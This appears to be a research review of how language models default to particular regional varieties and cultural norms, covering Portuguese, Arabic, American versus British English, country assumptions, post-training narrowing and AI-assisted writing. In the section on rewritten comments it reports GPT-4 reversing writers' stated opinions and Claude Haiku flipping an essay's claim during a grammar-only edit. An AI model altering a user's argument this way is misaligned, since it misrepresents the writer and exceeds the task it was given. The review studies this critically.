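Writing a post requires using regional words without a reminder, which is harder than choosing them from a list. Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in Portuguese in *P3B3*. They wrote 74 everyday conversations about subjects for which Portugal and Brazil use different words, such as buses (*autocarro* in Portugal, *ônibus* in Brazil), and avoided clues to either country. Models replied either with no instruction about the variety or after an instruction to use one of the two. Scores range from 0 (fully Brazilian) to 100 (fully European).

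| Model | No variety named | Told to use European Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.3 | 67.8 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 17.8 | 90.7 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 22.5 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.4 | 92.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.2 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 99.8 |

Most models could write European Portuguese but didn't do so by default. Gemini 3 Flash scored the replies, including its own. Its scores agreed well with those of two language experts, and a separate classifier gave Gemini's default replies nearly the same score. Brazilian forms are a reasonable guess when nothing points to Portugal, since Brazil has far more speakers, but they become a problem when someone in Lisbon asks for help with a post without specifying European Portuguese.

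A persona prompt that names Portugal should produce results closer to the right-hand column. But models that started with weaker European Portuguese tended to drift back towards Brazilian forms in later replies, so a long thread may need reminders.

Models favour Spain's vocabulary in Spanish, but Brazil's in Portuguese and American usage in English, so the European variety isn't always the default. Each favoured variety has a large share of the available text.

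When language models write in Arabic, they default to Standard Arabic, a formal language that nobody speaks as a mother tongue. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on the dialects of eight countries, using requests built around tweets, song lyrics and other texts. The models understood dialect better than they produced it, and when they failed, it was mostly by replying in Standard Arabic. When they did use a dialect, they wrote it as fluently as Standard Arabic. One of the researchers needed 14 turns of conversation to get ChatGPT to answer in Egyptian Arabic.

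A model's default wording can also fail to match any one regional variety. *Teaching a Multilingual Translation Model Regional Varieties* (2026) used a general translation model to translate English versions of Spanish sentences back into Spanish. *Vosotros*, Spain's informal plural "you", appeared in 7.2% of the translations but 21.2% of the originals from Spain. Distinctively Latin American vocabulary appeared in 6.9% of the translations but 15.8% of the Latin American originals. The model underused the typical forms of both regions, partly because English "you" doesn't show how many people it addresses.

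Asking a language model to write in a dialect does not work well for some dialects. In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), 76 Bavarian speakers rated sentences that GPT-4o-mini had been asked to write in Bavarian. On a scale from 0 to 3, the sentences averaged 1.1 for how dialectal they were, compared with 2.5 for a human-translated sentence. The gap was smaller when speakers rated whether they would say such a sentence themselves, at 1.4 compared with 1.8. The size of both gaps is uncertain because the survey included only one human sentence, but a native speaker who checked 100 of the generated question-and-answer pairs found that 70% of the questions were in Standard German.

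## Where the gaps come from

The gaps probably come from unequal training data, post-training, and the prompt's language and wording. A model that writes Brazilian Portuguese by default but European Portuguese on request has learned both, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain its default. Most of the evidence comes from studies of spelling, factual questions and questionnaires rather than social media posts.

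### American English in the training data

Few collections of training text record where each author lives, so it is hard to check whether a country is under-represented. For American and British English, spelling and vocabulary give clues to a text's origin. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British words with the same meaning, then looked for both forms at each stage of development, from the training text to the answers of finished models. Of these pairs, 1,538 differ in spelling (color, colour) and 275 are different words (flashlight, torch).

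Word pairs miss grammar and phrasing, so Nayeem and Rafiei also devised a score called DiAlign. It splits a text into overlapping phrases of two to five words and drops phrases that contain names or consist only of words like "of the". It then looks up how often each remaining phrase occurs in American and British books, using Google's counts. The score for a phrase g is:

LR(g) = log₂(f_US(g) / f_UK(g))

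Here f_US and f_UK are the phrase's frequencies in the two sets of books, so a positive score points to American English. Phrases with very different frequencies get more weight, as do those that contain a word from the list. DiAlign adds up the American evidence (S_US) and the British evidence (S_UK) separately, and the text's American share is:

P_US = S_US / (S_US + S_UK)

Suppose a text contains "on the weekend", which is four times as common in the American books, and "at the weekend", which is eight times as common in the British ones. Their scores are +2 and −3. After weighting, the scores become 1.2 and 2.3, so the American share is 34% and DiAlign classes the text as British. On 1,500 short news passages from HuffPost and the BBC, DiAlign identified the right country 93% of the time.

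American forms were more common in all six pretraining collections that Nayeem and Rafiei examined. The last column shows the share of sampled documents that DiAlign classified as American.

| Collection | American spelling | American vocabulary | American documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (unpublished novels) | 87% | 75% | 80% |
| Wikipedia | 73% | 61% | 72% |
| C4 (web pages) | 75% | 67% | 74% |
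| RefinedWeb (web pages) | 77% | 68% | 74% |
| RedPajama (mixed) | 76% | 66% | 72% |
| Dolma (mixed) | 77% | 68% | 75% |

The same pattern appears in 21 public post-training datasets. Of the 28.9 million occurrences of the listed words, 76.17% were American, and the share ranged from 65% to 90% across datasets. It was 81% in the datasets used to teach models which answers people prefer or consider safe.

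Post-training data may be more American than pretraining data. When each word pair counts equally, American spellings average 89% across the 21 post-training datasets and 78% across the six pretraining collections. For vocabulary, the averages are 76% and 68%. Some post-training datasets, such as OpenHermes 2.5, consist of text written by earlier models, so newer models may pick up an American default from them.

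Whether these shares are too high depends on the standard. Nayeem and Rafiei compare them with an even split. But the United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so text proportional to population would be about 83% American. By that standard, most of the pretraining collections contain too little American English. But British conventions are common in India, Nigeria and Australia too, and including those countries would lower the expected American share.

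The word counts are also approximate, because they ignore meaning. "Program" counts as American even when a British programmer uses it for software, and "lift" counts as British even when an American writes about lifting a box. Nayeem and Rafiei removed one such pair, "mail" and "post", from a dataset in which "post" usually meant an online post.

### From training text to finished answers

The next stage is tokenisation, which splits each word into the tokens that the model processes. GPT-4o's tokeniser averages 2.65 tokens for the American spellings and 2.77 for the British ones. For the vocabulary pairs, it averages 2.21 tokens for the American words and 2.57 for the British. Eight of the nine tokenisers that Nayeem and Rafiei tested split American spellings into fewer tokens than British ones, and all nine did so for American vocabulary.

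Tokenisers usually give common strings their own token, so a shortage of British text could produce this gap. But British spellings are also often longer, as in "colour", "travelling" and "programme", and longer words tend to need more tokens. The developer's location seems to matter little. StableLM 2 has a British developer, but it splits every listed word as GPT-4 does because its tokeniser is based on OpenAI's.

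Nayeem and Rafiei then tested whether models assign a higher probability to British or American spellings. They put both spellings of a word into the same bare sentence, such as "The word is colour", and kept only pairs of sentences with equal numbers of tokens. They scored each sentence by averaging −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token, so a higher score means a less probable sentence. In all ten models tested, which had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the British sentence scored higher in every pair.

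The average gap for the five base models was between 0.19 and 0.30 per token. In a sentence of six tokens, a gap of 0.2 makes the American version about 3.3 times as probable. The token counts were equal, so the extra tokens in British words cannot explain this result. But the sentences don't indicate where the writer lives, so the test doesn't show which spelling a model would favour after "I live in Leeds".

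Finally, ten models answered 300 search-engine questions and 300 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Each prompt asked for a 50-word answer in either "English" or "British English". The table shows, for seven of the models, the share of answers that DiAlign classed as American.

| Model (developer's country) | Search questions, "English" | Search questions, "British English" | Reddit questions, "English" | Reddit questions, "British English" |
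|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (US) | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (US) | 76% | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (US) | 75% | 47% | 69% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 75% | 42% | 73% | 40% |
| Mistral Small 24B (France) | 74% | 48% | 72% | 39% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B (UK) | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |
| Falcon3 7B (UAE) | 74% | 66% | 66% | 63% |

Models from China, France and Britain were about as American by default as those from the United States. This fits the explanation that the bias comes from training text, since developers everywhere draw on much the same web. DiAlign classed 72% to 80% of documents in the pretraining collections as American, and the models' default answers were American to about the same degree. On this rough comparison, the models reproduce the imbalance in their training text without adding to it.

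Asking for British English made a large difference in the bigger models and almost none in the smallest. The answers that still scored as American may not be errors, because DiAlign relies on how often phrases appear in books. An answer about American football may count as American even with perfect British spelling. Such subjects could explain why the request worked less well on search questions than on Reddit ones. The test did not include British people's answers to the same questions, which would have shown how many answers the score misclassifies.

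Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that finding the same imbalance at every stage does not prove that the imbalance at one stage causes it at the next. Proving that would require retraining a model on rebalanced text, or replacing its tokeniser, and checking whether its answers changed.

### What post-training changes

Post-training is easier to study because some developers publish versions of a model from before and after it. Nayeem and Rafiei compared such pairs from five model families and found that the penalty for British spellings was higher after post-training in all five. It nearly doubled in StableLM 2, from 0.21 to 0.40 per token, but rose only from 0.21 to 0.23 in Ministral. The American slant of post-training data could be responsible. Post-training might also make models more confident in general, which would widen the gap between any common word and a rarer one.

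The effect of post-training on subject matter is closer to what happens in posts. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared base and post-trained models from eight families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. They asked each model for a solution to climate change, using 64 wordings such as "the best approach" and "the most promising pathway", and collected 50 answers to each. They also tested larger post-trained models, including four commercial models and one specialised in climate, for a total of 92,800 answers.

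GPT-5 mini extracted the key terms from each answer, and the researchers sorted these terms into 48 topics, partly by hand. To measure diversity, they represented each term as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then averaged the distance between all pairs of terms from the same model and prompt:

σ = average of d(w_i, w_j) over all pairs i < j

Here d is the cosine distance between two terms, which is 0 if they are identical. Peter and colleagues kept repeated terms in the calculation, so a model that proposed solar power in all 50 answers would score close to 0.

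Base models gave the most diverse answers. Post-trained models of the same size were less diverse, and larger post-trained models were less diverse still. Post-training made models mention renewable energy much more often, and political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power less often. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high in the large post-trained models as in the small base models. For example, if a small base model mentioned it in 10 of 100 answers, a large post-trained model would mention it in about 83.

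The narrowing also appeared when Peter and colleagues asked about poverty and homelessness instead of climate change. Average diversity fell from 0.71 in the base models to 0.59 in the large post-trained ones. Universal basic income and retraining for workers became more common, while reforms affecting landlords and pensions became rarer.

Differences between the prompts may explain some of the effect. The post-trained models received an instruction ("In a sentence, describe…"), while the base models continued a text that began "If I had to describe…". A base model can easily continue past the first sentence and bring in other subjects, which would make its answers look more diverse. Extracting only relevant terms reduces this problem but may not remove it.

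None of the prompts named a country, so the study cannot show whether post-training changes what a model writes for India or Britain. It suggests that post-training can push answers to an open question towards a few topics. "What inspires you?" is also an open question, so post-training is a plausible reason for the public achievements and praise in GPT-4's posts.

Even so, narrower topics would not necessarily make countries look more alike. They would flatten the differences between countries if post-training pushed every country's posts towards the same theme, such as perseverance. But if it pushed Indian posts towards the space agency and British posts towards the health service, the difference between the two countries could grow even as posts within each became more alike.

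Borah and colleagues suggested that heavier post-training shifts writing towards generic, Western norms. The climate results are consistent with a shift towards generic norms, but they can't show whether those norms are Western, because Peter and colleagues did not measure which countries' concerns the favoured topics reflect.

### What models assume when no country is named

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested the pull towards one country more directly. The researchers asked 32 models 44 factual questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age or the emergency phone number. They asked the questions in 12 languages without naming a country, then compared the models' answers with the correct ones for 49 combinations of language and country, including 20 countries for Spanish.

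Their measure of American bias covers the 11 languages other than English:

B_US = (share of responses that include the American answer) − (share of local answers that match the American one)

The subtraction accounts for coincidental matches, since some countries have the same rule as the United States. On average, 50% of responses included the American answer, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence, so the average bias was 0.24. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

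Most of the biased responses still gave a valid local answer. In 17.5% of all responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one, for example by listing the dialling code for the US after South Korea's. In another 8.7%, it chose an answer that was valid somewhere the language is spoken but also matched the American one, such as 911 for a question in Spanish. In only 6.5% did it replace the local answer altogether, for example by answering a French question about "the constitution" with the date of the American one. Posts have little room for lists of alternatives, so the 8.7% and 6.5% figures are probably a better guide to posts than the overall score.

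Mor-Lan and colleagues also measured which countries models favour within a language. For a country c, this regional bias is:

B_R(c) = P_obs(c) / P_exp(c)

P_obs is the country's share of the matches between model responses and correct local answers, and P_exp is the share it would have if the model favoured no country. A ratio of P_obs to P_exp above 1 means the country appears too often. In Spanish, the models favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Bolivia, Honduras and Nicaragua. In English, they favoured the United States over Australia, New Zealand and South Africa.

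Countries with more speakers of the language tended to have higher regional bias scores, which had a correlation of 0.64 with the logarithm of the number of speakers. A country with ten times as many speakers scored only 0.19 higher on average, so small countries did better than they would if representation were proportional to population. The number of speakers also leaves 59% of the variation unexplained. For example, the Democratic Republic of the Congo was under-represented despite having tens of millions of French speakers. The number of speakers may partly be a proxy for how much text a country puts online, which could be the more direct cause.

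To isolate the effect of post-training, Mor-Lan and colleagues prompted base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models with the same three neutral examples, such as a sum, followed by the question. American bias was higher after instruction tuning in every model family, while regional bias tended to fall. This is the best available evidence for the idea that post-training pulls models towards one Western country, the United States.

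However, much of the rise may come from instruction-tuned models listing more answers per response. The measure counts any response that includes the American answer, even as one item in a list, and the increase in the number of answers correlated at 0.95 with the increase in American bias. Counting only the first answer in each response would show whether models had become more likely to answer as if the user were American or just more likely to mention the United States.

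Bias also varied by subject. American bias was 0.30 for questions about government and public life but only 0.07 for leisure and culture, which are probably more common subjects for posts. Leisure and culture had the largest regional bias, at an average distance of 0.69 from the neutral value of 1. That category had only three questions, though, and two were about retirement age and family size.

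Models still made errors when the prompt named the country. Among models that answered over 70% of these questions correctly, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors, though not necessarily more often in total, because they made fewer errors. Greater accuracy about other countries had not removed their tendency to default to American answers, much as models that could identify which dishes suit an Indian wedding still put the wrong ones in stories.

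### English and Chinese prompts

The American answers to Spanish and Korean questions show that models do not reliably infer the intended country from the language of a prompt. The language might still affect the values in a response. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave GPT the same psychological tests in English and Chinese. Its answers in Chinese were more interdependent, with more emphasis on relationships and the group, and more holistic, with more emphasis on context.

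Dolan (2026) reports in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* that the researchers ran each test 100 times in each language on a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and on ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. In one test, the models chose between pairs of circles to show how close a person is to relatives or colleagues, and they picked circles with more overlap when the prompt was in Chinese. In another, they judged whether someone's personality or situation explained their behaviour, and they emphasised the situation more when the prompt was in Chinese.

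A test with advertising slogans is closer to the task of writing posts. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT favoured an insurance slogan about "your family's future" when asked in Chinese and one about "your future" when asked in English. The model only had to choose between ready-made slogans, so the result doesn't show that it would write about family more often in Chinese.

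In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, however, Sun and Wang (2025) found no overall effect of prompt language in any of their four main experiments. They tested eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and ERNIE 4.5, using 30 to 60 items per task, compared with only 4 to 12 in the original tests. Prompt language did affect some models on particular tasks, including GPT on two of them, but no model showed a consistent pattern.

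The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Running the same few items 100 times gives a precise estimate for those items but little evidence about others, so Lu and colleagues may have found a real effect that doesn't extend to new questions. Sun and Wang could not repeat the original tests exactly because Lu and colleagues had not released their items. Sun and Wang also made the models justify their answers. In one experiment, they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, which could easily hide any effect of the language itself.

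When Lu and colleagues added "You are an average person born and living in China" to an English prompt, the answers moved close to those the models gave in Chinese. A persona prompt may therefore make up for much of the effect of language, at least on questionnaires.

Prompt language could still matter in countries where English is one of several languages. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), Zhang points out that people in Singapore and Malaysia often use English, although most English training text comes from more individualist countries. The same mismatch could affect Indians who ask for a post in English. Testing this would require making the same request in English, Hindi and Tamil, then comparing the results with posts written by people in each language.

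### The wording of the prompt

Prompt wording is the easiest cause to test because researchers can change one phrase and leave everything else alone. When Tao, Viberg and Baker named the country in their prompts to GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the models' answers moved closer to local survey results for 71% to 81% of countries and territories.

Adding detail to a persona can change the direction of the error. In Chae and colleagues' survey simulations, one-line personas exaggerated differences between countries, while long ones understated them.

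Using a label such as "from India" in a prompt amounts to requesting what is typical of Indians, but a person writing a post has no reason to be typical. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on how the researcher words the prompt, and a figure from one prompt may not hold for another.

### Causes shown by experiment

The evidence is strongest for the causes that researchers can change directly.

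| Possible cause | Comparison | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a country or variety | The same request with and without the name | Experiment |
| Prompt language | The same tests in English and Chinese | Experiments with conflicting results |
| Post-training as a whole | The same model before and after | Experiment, though prompts sometimes differed |
| American slant of post-training data | Share of American words in public datasets | Correlation |
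| Amount of training text from a country | Text or population compared with model output | Correlation |
| Tokenisation | Number of tokens in American and British words | Correlation |

Comparing a model before and after post-training shows the overall effect but not which part of the process caused it. Developers change the example answers, the preference data and the safety training together, and any of these could narrow the topics or favour American answers.

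Training data is probably the most important cause, though the evidence is only correlational. A model has to learn its associations with a country from somewhere, and base models already favour American spellings before post-training. But a shortage of text from a country does not predict which errors a model will make. It could lead to flattening, if the model falls back on what it writes for everyone, or to exaggeration, if the little text it has is mostly travel writing.

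Ignat and colleagues used the same five English prompt wordings for India and the UK, so neither the language nor the general phrasing can explain why GPT-4 used more work words for India when people used more for the UK. The prompts differed mainly in the country's name and the example post. If the examples did not cause the reversal, it probably comes from what GPT-4 had learned to associate with the two countries. Finding out whether it learned this before or during post-training would require the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI has not released.

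## What happens when people write with AI help

In the comparisons so far, the model wrote the whole text. Many people instead ask a model to finish their sentences or polish a draft. This is a separate kind of evidence because the person decides what to say and can reject the model's suggestions. If the finished text differs from what similar people write alone, or from the writer's own draft, the model is the likely cause.

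In some of these experiments, writers accepted or rejected each suggestion as they typed. In others, researchers ran finished texts through a model, and the writers never saw the result. The second kind of experiment shows how a model changes a text, but it probably overstates the effect on what people publish, since some writers would undo the changes.

### Autocomplete in India and the US

The most direct test in two countries comes from Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, who had each lived in one country all their lives. Each participant wrote four texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Each text had to be at least 50 words, a length similar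 to many posts, but none was for social media.

Agarwal and colleagues randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with GPT-4o. Whenever these participants paused, the model suggested up to ten words in grey, which they could accept by pressing Tab. The model's instructions included the topic but no country.

The researchers represented the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, was 0.44. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

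Texts from the same country also became more alike, with effect sizes of 0.26 for India and 0.33 for the US. The effect between countries was larger, which suggests that differences between countries narrowed somewhat beyond the general loss of variety. But the researchers did not test whether these effect sizes differ by more than chance. Each text also appears in many pairs, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

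A classifier trained to tell Indian from American texts was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5% when they wrote with it. Names of foods and festivals can reveal the writer's country, so emails requesting leave are a harder test. On those, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, while always guessing "India" would have been right for 55% of the AI-assisted emails. There were only 118 emails, but such a large drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Better grammar doesn't explain why the texts became more similar, because errors fell by similar amounts in both countries.

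The paper concludes that AI moved Indian writing towards American styles more than the reverse. With AI help, Indians' texts moved closer to Americans' unassisted texts (effect size 0.22), while Americans' texts moved less towards Indians' unassisted texts (0.12). Indians' heavier use of the tool may explain part of this difference. GPT-4o supplied 53% of the characters in the Indian texts and 42% in the American ones, and people who accept more suggestions will usually move further from their own style.

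### Who saved more time

Agarwal and colleagues also report that Americans gained more from the suggestions, but the result depends on the measure. With AI, the average time per text fell from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans. Indians saved more time, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The Americans come out ahead only when the researchers divide each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. That speed includes words people typed themselves, so accepting more suggestions tends to lower the score. For example, if two people both write 0.4 words per second, but one accepts two suggestions and the other four, they would score 0.2 and 0.1. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average task, compared with 19% for Americans, so they would probably have scored lower even if each suggestion had helped them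 just as much.

The paper's other evidence that AI helped Indians less is that they edited accepted suggestions in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. That gap is well within the margin of error of about 12 points. The paper finds it significant only because the test treated 100 resamples of the same data as independent observations. The experiment therefore provides better evidence that AI changed Indians' writing than that it helped them less.

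### Diwali with less detail

GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival, and the first celebrity it suggested was almost always Western. Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions, and none wrote about the first celebrity offered. Sushi appeared in three of the 36 food texts written with AI and none of the 24 written without it. The share of participants who chose Christmas was about the same with AI (14%) as without (13%). Indian public figures were less common with AI (44%) than without (54%), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

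The change is easier to see in the descriptions. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and setting off crackers over four days. Another, writing with AI, described family gatherings, gifts and a time of "happiness and warmth". Someone writing about biryani without AI specified the Malabar style, with nutmeg, lemon pickle and dates chutney, while someone writing with AI praised the dish's rich flavours and spices.

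These examples come from different people, and the researchers did not count how often each kind of detail appeared. They list firecrackers among the details missing from the AI-assisted Diwali texts, but the assisted text they quote mentions fireworks. The loss of detail is plausible, but the study doesn't show how common it is.

### What rewriting does to an author's traces

A writer's first language often leaves traces even in fluent English. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to recognise these traces in computer science abstracts and assign each abstract to one of eight groups: American, British, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The researchers inferred each author's group from names and affiliations, so some labels may be wrong.

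The better classifier's F1 score fell from 0.73 for abstracts published up to 2015 to 0.64 for 2016 to 2022 and 0.62 for 2023 to 2025. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and the final drop was not statistically significant. Utami and Sasano suggest that better machine translation started the trend, though changes in research topics may also have contributed.

When GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.46, a much larger drop than the one over time. The classifier recognised 56% of the British abstracts before the rewriting and 11% after it. Utami and Sasano attribute this to a drift towards American English, which would fit the American default in training data.

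However, their published figures suggest another explanation. There were 50 abstracts from each group, 400 in all. After rewriting, the classifier labelled about 114 of the oldest abstracts American, up from 58, but it also labelled about 86 Korean, up from 47. For rewritten abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Korean was the most common label, at about 168 out of 400. GPT-4o is unlikely to have made British authors write like Koreans, so it more likely gave everyone a similar style that matched none of the groups well. That is closer to a general machine style than to Americanisation.

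Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on personal traits in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. They had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B polish texts by people whose traits they knew, then used classifiers trained on unpolished writing to predict those traits from the polished texts. The table shows F1 scores and the share of the above-chance score lost after polishing.

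| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Chance | Share of signal lost | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% | 0.54 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% | 0.36 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% | 0.40 |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% | 0.43 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% | 0.34 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% | 0.43 |

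After rewriting, the classifiers also more often took authors to be older, male or Democrats, whatever they really were. The classifiers had been trained only on unpolished writing, so they may have missed traces of these traits that survived in a different form. The study did not test nationality, so it can't show whether polishing hides an author's country as effectively as it hides age.

### Values in rewritten comments

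Rewriting can also change what a text argues. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026) asked models to edit student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

In a separate trial with 100 Americans, essays by people who relied heavily on a model were nearly 70% more likely to be neutral on the question. The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a strong opinion may have relied on it more, which would explain part of the difference.

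*LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* (Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, 2025) studied people in both India and the US, using text much closer to social media posts. Participants replied to hostile Reddit threads about same-sex marriage and Islam. GPT-4 then rewrote 234 of the comments to make them constructive, using a prompt that gave the writer's country and stance. Another 51 participants wrote 102 comments and chose their own rewriting instructions, repeating the process until satisfied.

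GPT-4 labelled the passages in each comment with Schwartz's ten values, and two of the researchers corrected the labels. The table shows the share of labelled passages that expressed each value. Shahid and colleagues published country figures only for significant changes, so the first three American pairs are estimates based on the overall and Indian figures.

| Value | India: original, rewritten | US: original, rewritten | Original difference | Rewritten difference |
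|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 20.7%, 9.9% | 15.7%, 11.4% | +5.0 | −1.5 |
| Tradition | 13.5%, 6.3% | 6.6%, 3.7% | +6.9 | +2.6 |
| Conformity | 6.9%, 1.7% | 5.8%, 3.0% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| Benevolence | 12.4%, 22.0% | 11.8%, 20.5% | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Universalism | 27.1%, 43.7% | 32.4%, 41.7% | −5.3 | +2.0 |

In both countries, the three conservative values became less common, while the prosocial values, benevolence and universalism, became more common. The overall effect was larger for India (0.30, where 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium) than for the US (0.20). Rewriting also cut the gap between the countries in tradition by more than half. The gaps in security and universalism changed direction, but the new gaps are too small to count as clear reversals, so the main result is that the countries became more alike in the values expressed.

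GPT-4 could have changed Indians' comments more than Americans' even if it treated opponents of same-sex marriage the same way in both countries, because more of the Indians were opponents. In the first group of participants, 44% of the Indians who saw the marriage thread opposed same-sex marriage, compared with 10% of the Americans. In opponents' comments, passages about tradition fell from 29.9% to 9.4%, while passages about universalism rose from 16.9% to 44.5%. Supporters' comments changed much less.

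The labels are less certain than they look. The two researchers agreed closely on them (0.87 out of 1), but both started from the same GPT-4 labels, which probably made them more likely to agree. Epstein and colleagues found little agreement between ordinary readers.

### A loss of voice or a gain in civility

The claim that writers lost their voice is based mainly on changes of stance. When the values shifted in comments by opponents of same-sex marriage or Islam, the stance also moved towards neutrality or support in 91% of cases. One Indian participant wrote that gay marriage should not be legal because it would harm the country's culture. Although the prompt identified the writer as an opponent, GPT-4 wrote that legalisation would not necessarily affect Indian culture and would extend legal protections to everyone.

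The rewritten comments also scored higher for politeness. When new participants compared the two versions without knowing who wrote them, they said the rewritten one fitted their own values better about 60% of the time in both countries. An earlier experiment with Indians and Americans, *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024), found that AI help made comments less toxic and that most participants were satisfied with the result.

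Readers' own views affected their choices. Americans who supported same-sex marriage preferred the rewritten version 68% of the time, while American opponents preferred the original 57% of the time and Indian opponents 53%. The rewritten comments were also harder to read. Their score on the SMOG index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, rose from 7.9 to 15.4, though Shahid and colleagues interpret this increase as better readability.

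A comment can oppose same-sex marriage politely, but GPT-4 often replaced the writer's argument with its opposite as well as removing insults. Removing an insult may help the writer and the reader, but reversing the argument misrepresents the writer. The prompt may have encouraged the reversals by defining constructive comments as "balanced", so a request only to remove insults might change fewer opinions.

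A change in the text also doesn't mean that the writer has changed their mind. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that brief conversations with three commercial models temporarily shifted people's own reported values towards personal goals such as achievement, while concern for others changed little. The rewritten comments, by contrast, became more prosocial.

### Whether the effects build up

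Agarwal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which AI-assisted text becomes training data for later models, making writing even more uniform. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, examine this idea with a mathematical model. In one version, each writer's style eventually settles at:

p = (1 − λ)r + λq

Here r is the writer's preferred style, q is the assistant's style, and λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If two writers face the same pressure, the difference between their posts is (1 − λ) times the difference between their preferred styles. For example, if one writer would use a phrase in 30% of posts and the other in 20%, a λ of 0.4 shrinks the gap from 10 percentage points to 6.

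The assistant's style q cancels out when one writer's style is subtracted from the other's, so training the assistant on its users' text changes the style that everyone moves towards but doesn't bring the writers any closer together. They would move closer only if the pressure to conform rose. These results apply to an idealised model, and Thejaswi and colleagues tested them only in simulations, not on people's writing.

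### Machine text on Reddit

The effect on social media also depends on how many posts involve AI. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) searched for machine-generated text in 51 popular subreddits from 2022 to 2024. They counted a comment only if a detector, Fast-DetectGPT, gave at least a 99% probability that a machine had written it. The highest monthly share of these comments varied widely between subreddits.

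| Subreddit | Highest monthly share of comments | Month |
|---|---|---|
| r/teenagers | 8.5% | February 2023 |
| r/malefashionadvice | 7.7% | July 2023 |
| r/askscience | 6.3% | July 2023 |
| r/funny | 3.1% | May 2023 |
| r/politics | 1.3% | September 2023 |

Machine text was more common in communities for technical knowledge and some kinds of advice, but rare in those about mental health and suicide. About 2% of active users posted any, and it typically made up 10% to 40% of their comments. The figure for r/teenagers is doubtful, because the detector also flagged repetitive, unpunctuated comments posted there before ChatGPT's release. La Cava and colleagues attribute those comments to older text generators, but some may be human comments that the detector misclassified.

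The true shares are probably higher in most communities. Lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% doubled the estimate. The analysis also left out comments shorter than 250 tokens (roughly 190 words), which would exclude most posts as short as those in the India–UK comparison. Drafts that people wrote themselves and then polished with AI, the kind of text most of these experiments studied, are probably harder to detect.

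There are also signs that writing on Reddit has become more uniform. Sourati and colleagues found that the complexity of creative stories there varied less after ChatGPT's release, and that the share of machine-written text helped predict this drop in variation. The link is tentative because their test predicted each month from the previous 20 months of data, and only two years of data followed the release.

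La Cava and colleagues grouped subreddits by purpose, such as advice or discussion, and did not break their results down by country. Their results can't show whether people in India post more machine text than people in Britain, or whether AI has made posts from the two countries more alike. Measuring either would require posts from national forums and a detector tested on each country's English, because a detector that misclassified Indian English as machine text would create a false difference.

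## Which remedies have been tested

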